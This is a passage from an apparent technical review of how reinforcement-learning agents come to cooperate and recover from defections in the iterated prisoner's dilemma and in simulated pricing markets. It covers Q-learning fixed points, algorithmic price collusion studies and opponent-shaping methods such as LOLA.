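Once both players prefer cooperation, one defection rarely ends it. A player who accidentally defects against a cooperator earns 5, which raises Q(D) from 1 to 2. Q(D) reaches 3.31 after three such accidents, 4.05 after five and 4.29 after six. Q(C) is at most 4.1, so the sixth accident makes the player prefer defection. After three accidents, a single defection by the other player is also enough, because it lowers Q(C) to 3.08. Moriyama and colleagues calculated from this that cooperation should last 86 rounds on average. In the simulations it lasted 73, compared with the 9 rounds they had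 predicted when they assumed that the first defection would end it.

Some pairs also resume cooperating soon after they stop. While both players defect, Q(D) falls quickly, and Q(C) doesn't change because neither is cooperating. If a player's Q(D) drops below its Q(C), that player tries cooperating again.

This kind of cooperation depends on estimates that are out of date. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse it in a game where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. They find a resting point at Q(C) = Q(D), where learners cooperate more often than they defect, provided that

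ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 4c, the limit is 0.5, which learners reach only if their starting estimates are high enough. Geng and colleagues call it a pseudo-equilibrium because defection is still the better move, and the players would discover this if they explored more.

### Three fixed points with one round of memory

A learner that remembers the last round can base its moves on what the other player did. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) found that three of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies can survive when two players take turns learning, each finding the best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. These three are symmetric fixed points, meaning that each is the best reply to itself after each of the four possible outcomes, including outcomes that the pair would normally never reach.

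| Strategy | Condition | At 5, 3, 1, 0 | With T = 4 | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | Any δ | Any δ | Mutual defection continues |
| Grim trigger (memory-one) | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ above 0.5 | δ above 0.33 | Mutual defection |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Never | δ above 0.5 | CC within two rounds |

Defecting once against win-stay, lose-shift earns T and then P instead of R twice. With the second round discounted, cooperating is better if

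R + δR > T + δP, which gives δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the bound is 2/2 = 1. A discount factor must be below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not a fixed point, however patient the learners are. Reducing T to 4 halves the gain from defecting and lowers the bound to 0.5.

Tit for tat fails because a tit-for-tat player can do better against another one by dropping the strategy. Suppose the first player has just defected against a cooperator. If it keeps playing tit for tat, it earns S, T, S, T, ... If it cooperates from then on, it earns S once and then R in every round, which is better for a patient player because 2R exceeds T + S. Geng and colleagues find that in their game a learner facing tit for tat switches to always cooperating if δ is above c/b, and otherwise to always defecting.

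At the usual payoffs, the only cooperative fixed point is grim trigger, which cannot return to cooperation after a defection. When T is 4 and δ is above 0.5, win-stay, lose-shift is also a cooperative fixed point. Counting cooperative moves cannot distinguish the two until a player defects, after which only the win-stay, lose-shift pair returns to cooperation.

Exploration can also make grim trigger unstable. Geng and colleagues find that this happens when players are very patient and explore little, while win-stay, lose-shift remains stable. A likely reason is that when a learner cooperates after DD, there is a small chance that the other player is exploring and cooperates too, which restores CC. For a very patient player, the prospect of a long run of cooperation outweighs the payoff lost by trying. At the usual payoffs, if the other player makes an exploratory move in 0.5 per cent of rounds,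 trying is worthwhile once δ exceeds about 0.995.

### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) examine which fixed point two learners reach. They were motivated by concern that pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without any agreement. They prove that Q-learners can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift in self-play, where both players choose their moves from the same Q-table.

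Learners reach cooperation by way of lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after mutual defection (DD) and defects after every other outcome. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation (CC) and DD. Lose-shift is not a fixed point, so learners do not settle on it.

The theorem requires the pair to start in DD with a table that favours defection in every state. The starting estimates must also be "optimistic enough", which comes down to three conditions:

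- The value of cooperating after DD is above P/(1 − δ), the value of permanent mutual defection.
- It is also below (P + δR)/(1 − δ²), the value of alternating between DD and CC.
- The value of cooperating after CC is above that second bound and above the value of defecting after DD, but below R/(1 − δ), the value of permanent mutual cooperation.

With T = 4, the other payoffs as usual and δ = 0.6, the three bounds are 2.5, 4.375 and 7.5. Suppose the learner values cooperation at 3 after DD and at 5 after CC, and defection at 4 after DD and at 6 after CC. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, it then goes through three phases:

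1. Both players defect, and the value of defecting after DD falls from 4 towards 2.5. After 27 rounds it drops below 3, and both players cooperate. They have reached lose-shift.
2. The pair alternates between CC and DD. The value of defecting after CC falls from 6 and drops below 5 after ten more rounds. Both players now cooperate after CC as well, which makes the strategy win-stay, lose-shift.
3. The pair stays at CC, and the value of cooperating there rises from 5 towards 7.5.

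The learner starts to cooperate because its starting estimates are high. Its estimates for defection fall with experience, while its estimates for cooperation stay high until it tries them. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection (DD) started at 2 instead of 3, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the pair would defect forever.

The temptation payoff T does not affect this path. Two players who share a table and never explore always make the same move, so neither ever defects alone. They would follow the same path at T = 5, where win-stay, lose-shift is not a fixed point. T matters only if they explore. A learner who defects alone after CC, and learns what follows, comes to value defecting at 4 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 7.3 when T is 4, which is less than the 7.5 for cooperating. When T is 5, the value is 8.3, and the learner starts to defect.

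For the same reason, learners that never explore do not learn how to respond to a lone defection. They defect after CD and DC because their starting table specifies defection in those states. This happens to be the right response, so such a pair would still recover if an experimenter forced one player to defect.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to learners who explore. If the learning rate α and the exploration probability are small enough, the pair reaches a cooperative strategy with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. However, the formal statement counts lose-shift as cooperative alongside win-stay, lose-shift, even though two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of all rounds. The theorem covers how soon the pair reaches one of these strategies, but not how long it stays there.

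In simulations, Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of learning rate and exploration probability 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and the learners did not come to cooperate in any run where they made the lower-valued move 20 per cent of the time. The payoffs favoured cooperation, because exploiting a cooperator gained a player only 0.2 points and mutual cooperation was worth 1.6 points more than mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore needed a discount factor of only 0.125, and the learners used 0.6. The learners behaved similarly under other payoffs for which T − R equals P − S.

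The team also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. They could not set the network's starting estimates directly, so they first trained it for 500 steps against an opponent that moved at random, against which it is best to always defect. The network then played against itself while its exploration probability fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It learned to cooperate first after CD, then after DD and CC. At around step 6,000 it returned to defecting after CD, which completed win-stay, lose-shift.

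The theorem does not cover these runs, because it requires cooperating to have a higher value after CC than after DD. Against a random opponent, the previous round does not affect what comes next, so the two values should be equal. The networks also took a different path to cooperation, without passing through lose-shift. The runs are evidence that cooperation can emerge under wider conditions than the proof covers, at least when temptation is mild.

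### Patience, learning rate and exploration

*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, by Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), examines two learners with separate tables of estimates that start near zero. In this paper, "memory" refers to how long an estimate lasts, not how many rounds a player can look back. After ten updates, a starting value still makes up 90 per cent of an estimate at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 35 per cent at a rate of 0.1.

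When the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, both players behaved much like win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated often. Otherwise they became tolerant of each other's defections, and eventually they stopped cooperating and always defected. Ding and colleagues suggest treating tolerance as an early warning that cooperation will collapse. This fits the other results, because a learner that goes unpunished for defecting raises its estimate of defection's value.

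Patience and slow learning therefore help, but neither gives a threshold for cooperation that applies to every game. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) looked for one by simulating 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings. Each combination had 100 matches of a million rounds, with learning rates and exploration probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. A pair counted as cooperative if its final strategies led out of mutual defection and neither player ended up exploited more than half the time. This definition excludes grim trigger but includes pairs that alternate between CC and DD, so the share of cooperative pairs does not measure how often players cooperate.

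Schaefer took the threshold from a model of evolving populations with random shocks, called stochastic replicator dynamics. In this model, grim trigger spreads among defectors only above a threshold share, as tit for tat does. The threshold is like a ridge between two valleys, one for cooperation and one for defection, and the energy a ball would gain by rolling into each valley measures how strongly it attracts the population. If E꜀ and E_d are the energies for cooperation and defection, cooperative pairs begin to appear among Q-learners at about

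E꜀/E_d = K(α) × ε × δ/(1 − δ).

At a given learning rate, learners that explore ten times as often need a ratio ten times as high, and so a game more favourable to cooperation. But the rule is partly a fit to the results, because Schaefer estimated the factor K(α) from the same simulations. He leaves a theoretical derivation to later work.

The rule worked best where grim trigger's own condition was easily met. In those games, cooperative pairs became much more common over a narrow range around the threshold. Closer to the limit of that condition, some slow learners cooperated where the rule predicted defection. Win-stay, lose-shift appeared near the threshold, and always cooperate tended to replace it in still more favourable games. The fixed points do not explain this replacement, since always cooperate is not one of them.

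The simulations did not include the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Schaefer rescales each game so that P is 0 and T is 1, which puts R at 0.5 for those payoffs, and the lowest R simulated was 0.525. Win-stay, lose-shift can be a fixed point only when R is above 0.5, so sufficiently patient learners could sustain it in every simulated game.

Starting estimates mattered here too. In the main simulations, every estimate started at the value of permanent mutual cooperation. When estimates started at the value of permanent mutual defection instead, fewer pairs cooperated, but the threshold still predicted where cooperation began. The correlation between the learners' cooperation rates and those of people in 24 versions of the game was above 0.8. Schaefer took the human data from a compilation by Dal Bó and Fréchette.

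The effect of exploration is less clear. More exploration made cooperation harder to reach in Schaefer's and Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, but Ding and colleagues found no consistent direction and report that the effect depends on which repeating patterns of moves the pair has settled into. Exploration can help a pair out of mutual defection, but it can also interrupt cooperation.

### Random fluctuations

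When two agents learn from a limited number of rounds, their estimates fluctuate, and these fluctuations can push the pair out of defection even when defection is a stable fixed point. Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn studied this effect in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023).

Geng and colleagues measure the effect by having learners average what they learn over a batch of B rounds before each update. The fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√B, so cutting the batch from 100 rounds to 25 doubles them. In a one-round game called the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, pairs that started out defecting switched to cooperation sooner when batches were smaller. The rate of these switches falls exponentially as batches grow.

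Fluctuations can also end cooperation. With rare exploration, Stag Hunt pairs leave defection more often than they leave cooperation if R + S > T + P. No prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because T is larger than R and P is larger than S. Fluctuations therefore need not favour cooperation in the same way when learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma. When learners remember one round, retaliation changes the value of each move, and in simulations of the repeated game, learners switched from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

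### Learners with separate tables

Players that share a table can coordinate more easily than separately trained learners. In the worked example, both players begin to cooperate after DD in the same round because they use the same estimates. Two players with separate tables might begin at different times, and the first to cooperate would then earn 0. If it valued its best move after CD at 4, its estimate for cooperating after DD would fall from 3 to 2.94, and it could go back to defecting. Each failed attempt reduces the optimism that the theorem relies on.

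Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that learners with separate tables still cooperate "most of the time". Those learners keep switching between several strategies but mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. Proving a result for them would require working out how much time they spend playing each strategy, which is much harder than following one path to a fixed point.

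For learners with separate tables, Geng and colleagues prove that if each player's prescribed move is strictly the best reply in every state, small disturbances to the value estimates die out under the average learning dynamics. The result also holds for actor–critic learners, which store a policy separately from their value estimates. A pair that has learned win-stay, lose-shift can therefore recover from a small shift in its estimates as well as from a single defection. The proof does not show that learners will reach such a pair of strategies in the first place. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* shows that when players take turns to learn, the second player must also start with a suitable strategy, even if both try every move in every state indefinitely.

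Learners can reach other forms of cooperation if they choose between whole strategies instead of single moves. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues let agents choose among strategies that cooperate with set probabilities after the other player cooperates or defects, and rewarded each strategy with its long-run payoff against the current population. The agents started with all strategies equally likely, then moved to always defect, then to tit for tat, and then to generous tit for tat, much as Nowak and Sigmund's evolving populations had. After that they cycled between generous tit for tat, always cooperate and anti-tit-for-tat, and cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. A Q-learner choosing single moves cannot settle on generous tit for tat because, apart from exploration, its table prescribes only one move in each state.

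The two learners in each of Schaefer's pairs had separate tables but always the same learning rate and exploration probability, so the results are weak evidence about how a fast learner and a slow one would play together. In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, whether cooperation returned depended on that difference in learning speed.

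## Does a return to cooperation after a forced defection prove that agents enforce it?

Two learners may return to cooperation after a forced defection because each has learned to punish defectors, so that neither gains by defecting. But they may also return because their strategies lead back to cooperation from almost any starting point, even if one of them would gain by defecting. Economists have studied this difference most closely in pricing algorithms, because they want to know whether the algorithms collude or just charge high prices.

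### Price competition as a prisoner's dilemma

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges pᵢ while its rival charges pⱼ sells

qᵢ = exp(8 − 4pᵢ) / [exp(8 − 4pᵢ) + exp(8 − 4pⱼ) + 1]

units and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. If both firms charge about 1.473, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price, so this is the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price.

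If the firms can choose only between these two prices, they play a prisoner's dilemma in which the monopoly price is cooperation and the competitive price is defection. The formula gives the payoffs T = 0.368, R = 0.337, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118.

With more prices to choose from, a firm can defect by a little or a lot. The most profitable reply to the monopoly price is a price of about 1.66, which earns a profit of 0.412. With T = 0.412, grim trigger sustains the monopoly price if δ is at least (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95, well above this threshold.

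### The forced undercut

The firms were Q-learners that chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, giving 225 (15 × 15) states. They explored less over time, and a session ended once neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the firms eventually earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought over competitive prices.

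The researchers then forced one firm to undercut the other for one period in each of 1,000 sessions. The firm switched to the price that earned the most against its rival's current price, then returned to its learned strategy. The rival responded by cutting its own price. Both firms then gradually raised their prices to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the undercut lowered the firm's total discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the firms had learned to reward cooperation and punish defection.

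Other results in the paper support this reading. With δ at 0.35, where the threat of later punishment has little effect, the firms gained only 16 per cent of the extra profit. Firms without memory, which cannot punish, also gained little. A third result is weaker evidence. After a small forced cut, both firms lowered their prices further before returning. This would be hard to explain as a steady drift back to the old prices, but a strategy table can send any pair of prices to any other, so prices can move further from their old level before returning even if nothing is being punished.

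Learners can also return to cooperation when they cannot punish defection. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) studied learners without memory in a two-price version of this market. Unlike Calvano and colleagues' firms, these learners never stopped exploring. As in Moriyama and colleagues' simulations, their estimates of the value of defection fell until they tried cooperating again, and both switched to the high price at about the same time. When the two learners were made to update at separate times, a learner that raised its price faced a rival still charging the low price, and the pair no longer returned to lasting cooperation.

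### When every state leads back

Once exploration stops, each state leads to exactly one next state. Conjeaud and colleagues call the graph of these transitions a response graph. Every path in it ends in an attractor, which is either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle.

Calvano and colleagues drew such graphs for their firms and found that in 92 per cent of sessions, all 225 states led back to the long-run prices. They took this as a sign of robust cooperation, because the firms recovered even when both had deviated.

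Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, draw the opposite conclusion from a nearly identical result. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, turned learning off and repeated the forced undercut. Prices returned in 98.2 per cent of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. But in 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor. These pairs would have returned after any disturbance, so their return does not show that they were punishing the undercut.

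To see how much of this came from training, the researchers ran the same test on 1,024 pairs whose tables held random values.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| States leading to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced deviations followed by a return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Periods until the return, on average | 5.1 | 14.1 |
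| Returns that ended at clearly raised prices | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Even random strategies usually returned after a forced defection, so a return alone is poor evidence that agents have learned to enforce cooperation. But training made returns faster and more reliable, and raised the prices the pairs returned to.

Conjeaud and colleagues compared the shape of the reaction to price cuts instead of the rate of return to cooperation. They tested trained learners against a baseline of learners that had made only one update. A clustering algorithm could tell the two groups apart when trained learners always updated at the same time, but mostly could not when they updated separately and knew only the rival's average price since their own last update. A clear difference shows that training shaped the reaction, but the reaction may still be too weak to make undercutting unprofitable.

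A single attractor doesn't rule out enforcement either. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to CC from every state by the same path whatever the payoffs. But a patient player gains by defecting when T is 5 and not when T is 4, so an observer can't tell from the return alone whether defecting is worthwhile.

### A forced price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period. A higher price sends customers to the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. The rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both firms' prices returned as they had after an undercut. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had reported the same reaction in 2024.

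This rules out a response specific to undercutting but not enforcement, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, because a strategy can keep players on a path by punishing every departure from it. Win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium even though it also responds to some cooperative moves by defecting.

A table with one period of memory is complex enough to hold a proper punishment rule. The researchers showed this by writing two such rules by hand into the same table the learners used. One rule punished a rival for exactly the five periods in which it undercut and then forgave it, while the other never forgave. The learners did not learn either rule.

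They also compared each agent's learned response to its rival's price with the price that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation between the two was weak, at 0.18. This is weaker evidence against enforcement, because an effective punishment need not be the most profitable price in that period.

### Partners from other runs

An agent that has learned a general rule for cooperating and punishing should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, with learning still off, and measured the outcome with a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index fell from 0.669 for the original pairs to 0.134 for the new ones. It was about as low, at 0.138, for agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so differences in the prices the agents were used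 to don't explain the fall.

Calvano and colleagues re-matched their agents and let them keep learning. The new pairs at first kept only about 20 per cent of the extra profit, compared with 85 per cent before. They then regained much of it, and their strategies settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. An experimenter who saw only the later periods could easily mistake this relearned cooperation for cooperation the agents had brought with them.

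The agents also did badly against an opponent that was ready to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each agent with a scripted grim-trigger player and started the match at cooperative prices. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut that player and set off permanent punishment. Some of them may have been reacting to an unfamiliar starting price, but they had no rule that kept them cooperating with a player that punishes undercutting.

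These results show that cooperation depended on the particular pair of agents. The agents may still have enforced it within that pair, since a punishment that works only on one partner can deter that partner.

### Whether defecting pays

Whether agents enforce cooperation depends on whether an agent could earn more by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm the earlier finding for single-period undercuts, which were unprofitable in 946 of their 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). On average, an undercut gained a firm 0.035 at first but cost it 0.208 in later discounted profit.

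But a firm could also plan several moves ahead. If the partner's strategy is fixed, choosing the best price in each of the 225 states is a problem for one decision-maker, so dynamic programming can solve it exactly by calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The best plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent's learned strategy on average, and 94 per cent more at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

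A single defection can lower a player's total payoff even when defecting in every round would raise it. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The first player defects only after being exploited (CD), and the second uses win-stay, lose-shift. If an experimenter forces the first player to defect once, the outcomes are DC, CD, DD and then CC. The first player earns 5, 0 and 1 instead of three payoffs of 3, so the defection lowers its total. If it always defected, it would alternate between 5 and 1, for a discounted total of 61.0, compared with 60 for steady cooperation. The single defection lowers its total mainly because the first player then returns to its usual strategy and cooperates while the second player defects.

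These findings seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues' equilibrium statistics. In about half of the sessions at their main settings, both firms played a best response at the prices they reached, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Firms rarely played a best response in all 225 states.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation let the firm change its price once and then return to the learned strategy, whereas theirs lets the firm change every later price too. The 2020 paper's description fits this reading, because it mentions solving linear equations, and the equations would be non-linear if the firm chose the best price at every later step. If this reading is right, both sets of figures can be correct. But the 2020 paper calls the result a best response, so the question is not fully settled.

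Differences in training may explain part of the gap. The main group of 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, with regular restarts. When the researchers trained five more pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the usual gain.

The best plan also requires exact knowledge of the partner's strategy, which no learner in this market has. The result therefore shows that the punishments would not deter a well-informed rival, but not that another learner would discover the plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that high prices last because the firms stop exploring and never try the profitable deviations.

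Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners can keep prices high without enforcement. Their Q-learners start with every estimate at zero, explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. With positive probability, they settle permanently on a high price because they have never learned that undercutting pays. The proof rests on a case in which every firm charges that price throughout the exploration period, so it doesn't show that the outcome is common. The same argument shows that they can settle on the competitive price. Chica and colleagues also show that some learned tables produce grim trigger, which does enforce high prices by deterring undercutting if the firms are patient enough.

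### Steadier punishment from other algorithms

The audit covers only table-based Q-learning under one set of market conditions. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic agents, in which one neural network sets prices and another estimates how much those prices will earn. The agents chose from a continuous range of prices and trained for 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning.

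Frick repeated the forced undercut in 100 runs, with each of the two agents as the defector. The undercut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In those cases, the rival punished for one period, and then both agents gradually returned to higher prices. Their reactions varied less from run to run than those of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. When the undercut was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a per cent.

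A pair that Frick examined more closely also responded selectively. Prices returned to a high level after a small deviation but settled near the competitive price after a large one. This is closer to enforcement than a return to high prices from every state, because a firm that undercut too far would lose the high prices for good. Other pairs had either one or two levels at which prices could settle.

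Frick also tested longer deviations. Of the one-period undercuts that were unprofitable, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when the firm repeated them for five periods. No other price Frick tested was a more profitable deviation on average. These checks cover much more than a single undercut, but unlike dynamic programming, they do not search every possible plan.

The 36 per cent is lower than the 41 per cent of undercuts that were unprofitable after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A firm that already charges the competitive price has little to gain from changing it, even if its rival never punishes. An unprofitable undercut is therefore evidence of enforcement only when prices are high. Frick describes the punishments only in the cases that passed the test, so the description shows that these agents can learn to punish undercutting but not that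 they usually do.

### Controls for the iterated prisoner's dilemma

An experimenter can run all of these checks more easily in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents with one round of memory have only four states. Learning should be off during the main test, so that a return to cooperation reflects the strategies the agents already have. The experimenter can then run a second test with learning on to see whether they relearn cooperation.

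Two cooperating players can deviate only by defecting, so to test a deviation toward cooperation, the experimenter has to force it when a player's strategy calls for defection. Suppose one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by mistake, and the experimenter makes its partner cooperate in the next round instead of defecting. The first player defects again, so the outcome is still DC and the return to CC takes one round longer. Between two generous tit-for-tat players, the same forced cooperation restores CC at once. The test therefore distinguishes agents that respond to cooperation by cooperating from agents that defect after any mismatch.

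**Unfamiliar partners.** In the pricing market, re-matching alone disrupted cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, any two strategies that cooperate after CC will keep cooperating when they meet, even if they respond differently to a defection, so the experimenter must force a defection in the new pairs too. For example, if a player using the memory-one version of grim trigger is forced to defect against a win-stay, lose-shift player, the two alternate between DD and DC and never return to CC.

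Randomly chosen policies provide a baseline for the recovery rate. Eight deterministic memory-one strategies cooperate after mutual cooperation (CC), which makes 64 ordered pairs. If the first player defects once, 26 of these pairs (41 per cent) return to CC. A recovery rate of 45 per cent among trained deterministic memory-one agents would therefore be weak evidence that training caused the recovery, while 95 per cent would be much stronger evidence. For agents with longer memories or neural networks, the experimenter can estimate the baseline by running untrained agents that start from mutual cooperation.

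With the partner's strategy fixed, the experimenter can compute the best response to it and check whether that response earns more than steady cooperation. For some agents, the answer is already known at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Only three of the eight strategies return to CC after one defection when they play themselves: always cooperate, a version of it that defects after DD, and win-stay, lose-shift. Against each of these, always defecting earns more than cooperating at any δ below 1. So if two identical agents limited to the eight strategies recover at these payoffs, they are not enforcing cooperation. Patient agents could enforce it with win-stay, lose-shift if T were 4, or with generous tit for tat if they could randomise.

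## Which training methods produce agents that cooperate and recover?

Agents that learn probabilities instead of fixed moves could learn generous tit for tat, but two agents that each simply pursue their own payoff seldom do. Training methods called opponent shaping do better because an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what the other learns. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by final payoffs, from which it is hard to tell what happens after a defection.

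### Why naive learners end in mutual defection

A policy-gradient learner repeatedly adjusts its probabilities of cooperating in the direction that most raises its expected payoff. It is naive if it treats the other player's strategy as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of naive learners with one round of memory and a discount factor of 0.96. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 0, −1, −2 and −3. The learners came to defect after every outcome and earned −1.98 per round on average, almost exactly the −2 that players get from permanent mutual defection.

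At these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2, the same ratio as in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. As in their populations with equal learning rates, players that start with random strategies reciprocate too little for cooperating to earn more points than defecting. Policy-gradient learners also lack the optimistic starting estimates that lead some Q-learners to try cooperating.

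### How LOLA rewards reciprocity

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adds a term to the gradient for the agent's influence on the other player's next learning step. Let x be the agent's parameter and y the other player's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. With several parameters each, the products below become matrix products. A naive opponent will change y by

Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y,

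where η is its learning rate. A LOLA agent evaluates its own payoff after this step. For a small step,

V₁(x, y + Δy) ≈ V₁(x, y) + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y.

The agent then differentiates with respect to x. The opponent's step Δy also depends on x, because the way the agent plays affects what the opponent gains by changing. Foerster and colleagues hold ∂V₁/∂y constant here, which gives

∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y) × (∂V₁/∂y).

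The naive gradient is ∂V₁/∂x. LOLA adds the remaining term, which multiplies the agent's gain from an increase in y by the effect of x on the opponent's gain from increasing y.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, each additional act of cooperation earns the opponent b(p − q) − c, where p and q are the agent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. Raising p by 0.1 increases this payoff by 0.1b, and raising q by 0.1 reduces it by the same amount. The extra term therefore pushes p up and q down, towards tit for tat.

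Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LookAhead, an older method that predicts and responds to the opponent's next learning step without trying to influence it, leads to unconditional defection.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents earned −1.06 per round with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from sampled matches, compared with −1 for steady cooperation. The paper also reports an 81 per cent probability of playing tit for tat with exact gradients. That figure is hard to interpret, because naive pairs scored 21 per cent on the same measure while hardly cooperating.

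Cooperation also depends on the learning rate each agent assumes the other has. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varied the assumed rate from 0.1 to 100 times the true rate, with 100 runs at each value. In a prisoner's dilemma between agents that can see each other's policies, LOLA pairs always defected when the assumed rate was far too low and almost always cooperated when it was about three times the true rate. Results in the iterated game were similar.

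### What follows an accidental defection

Foerster and colleagues show the learned cooperation probabilities only in a scatter plot. Zhao and colleagues list them for LOLA agents that had to infer each other's policies from observed moves, in a game equivalent to the original one. These agents cooperated with probability 0.93 in the first round, 1.00 after CC, 0.17 after CD, 0.99 after DC and 0.02 after DD.

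Suppose two such agents are cooperating and the first defects by mistake (DC). In the next round, the first cooperates with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.17, so the pair returns to mutual cooperation (CC) with probability 0.99 × 0.17, or about 0.17. Otherwise the pair nearly always moves to CD, with the players' roles swapped. Mutual cooperation takes an average of 7.2 rounds to return, as calculated from the first-passage equations. About 5 per cent of pairs fall into mutual defection first, and from there they take an average of 32 rounds to return to mutual cooperation.

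These agents could forgive much more often without making defection profitable. With a discount factor of 0.96, a player could cooperate after up to 48 per cent of its opponent's defections. A pair that forgave at this rate would return to cooperation in about two rounds.

Two agents that cooperate in nearly every round hardly ever reach CD, where one has cooperated and the other has defected. Their response to CD therefore barely affects their payoff, so training gives them little reason to become more forgiving. For the same reason, a high final cooperation rate is poor evidence that a pair can recover from a defection.

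### Repairing LOLA's assumptions

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents learn together. It could instead assume that its opponent is a LOLA agent, or an agent that expects a LOLA opponent, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence does not always converge. Its method, Consistent LOLA, trains two neural networks to output the players' learning steps. It penalises any difference between a player's step and the best shaping response to the other's step, so that each agent's expectation matches what the other does.

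Consistent LOLA learned stably over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA did. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, its agents reached a near-optimal total payoff but did not learn tit for tat, so it is unclear how they would respond to a defection.

LOLA can also move players away from stable resting points of the underlying game. Willi and colleagues show that Consistent LOLA can do the same, which disproves the common explanation that LOLA's inconsistent assumptions cause this fault. Stable Opponent Shaping addresses the fault by mixing LOLA with LookAhead and, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong convergence guarantees.

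LOLA also depends on how a program represents a policy. Suppose one program stores the log-odds of cooperating as θ, and another stores half the log-odds as φ. The gradient with respect to φ is twice as large, and each unit of φ moves the log-odds twice as far, so the same learning rate changes the policy four times as much. With neural networks, many sets of weights produce the same policy, and LOLA can update each differently.

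Zhao and colleagues' method, proximal LOLA (POLA), penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. An agent looks for the policy that earns the most after the other player's anticipated update, minus a penalty for departing from its current action probabilities. The ideal form of POLA always gives identical updates to two agents that behave identically. Practical versions only approximate the ideal form and usually need many simulated matches per update.

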